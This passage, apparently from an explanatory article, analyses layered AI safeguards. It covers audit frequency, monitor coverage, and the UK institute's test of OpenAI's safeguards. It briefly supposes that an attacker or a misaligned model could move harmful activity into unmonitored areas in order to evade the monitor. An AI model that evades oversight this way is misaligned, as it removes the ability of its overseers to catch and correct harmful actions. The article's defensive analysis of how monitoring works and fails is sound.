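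The UK institute sees delay as the main value of safeguards and doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse, because other developers will eventually build equally capable models at lower cost, some with weak protection. If society uses the delay to strengthen its defences, a safeguard that eventually fails can still prevent a good deal of harm.

### What audits add

An audit is mainly useful for finding a layer that has failed, and rarely stops an attack itself. Such a failure is easy to miss because the other layers keep working. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks. If one stops working, the stack blocks 99 percent of attacks instead of 99.9 percent. Ten times as many attacks get through, but the people running the system see almost the same number of blocked requests.

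Suppose a layer fails like this once every two years, at a random time, and stays broken until the next audit. With yearly audits, each failure lasts six months on average, so the layer is broken a quarter of the time and the stack's average miss rate is 0.33 percent. Monthly audits shorten the average failure to about two weeks and lower the average miss rate to 0.12 percent. Auditing monthly instead of yearly therefore prevents almost two thirds of the misses, although the audits themselves block no requests.

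An audit doesn't belong in the multiplicative prediction. If an analyst gave the audit a miss rate of 20 percent and multiplied it with the others, the prediction would include a fivefold improvement at every moment, even in the months before the audit takes place. The audit's benefit depends on how often layers break, how soon the auditor looks and whether anyone repairs what the auditor finds.

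Auditors need enough access to test the layers separately. When the UK institute examined OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI switched off some of them so that testers could probe individual parts, and let them read its monitoring models' reasoning. An outsider who can use only the finished product may never learn that one layer does nothing if another layer blocks the request first.

They also need to test the version that the public uses. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made several updates after the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying the final safeguards. The updates may have worked, but the six-hour figure applies to the system before them, and the test produced no equivalent figure for the released system.

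Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for an outside audit because the assessment is about Claude models.

### Coverage comes before strength

The simplest check for an auditor is whether a layer is running everywhere it should. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI had left some of its internal AI activity unmonitored. A monitor's miss rate applies only to the activity it covers, so a developer has to count every harmful action outside that coverage as a miss.

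If a monitor covers 80 percent of activity and misses 5 percent of the harmful actions it sees, it misses 24 percent of all harmful actions, assuming they are spread evenly. Cutting the 5 percent miss rate to 1 percent would lower the total only to 20.8 percent, while extending the original monitor to 95 percent of activity would lower it to 9.8 percent. If an attacker or a misaligned model can tell which activity is unmonitored and move there, the monitor misses all the harmful actions, and only wider coverage helps.

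Coverage also depends on whether the monitor can intervene. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour in most of its products, but leaves out one programming interface because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. That exception may be sensible, since the model can do less harm without tools. For some other requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests into one conversation or pause that conversation automatically. Even where the monitor can intervene, it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before it reacts.
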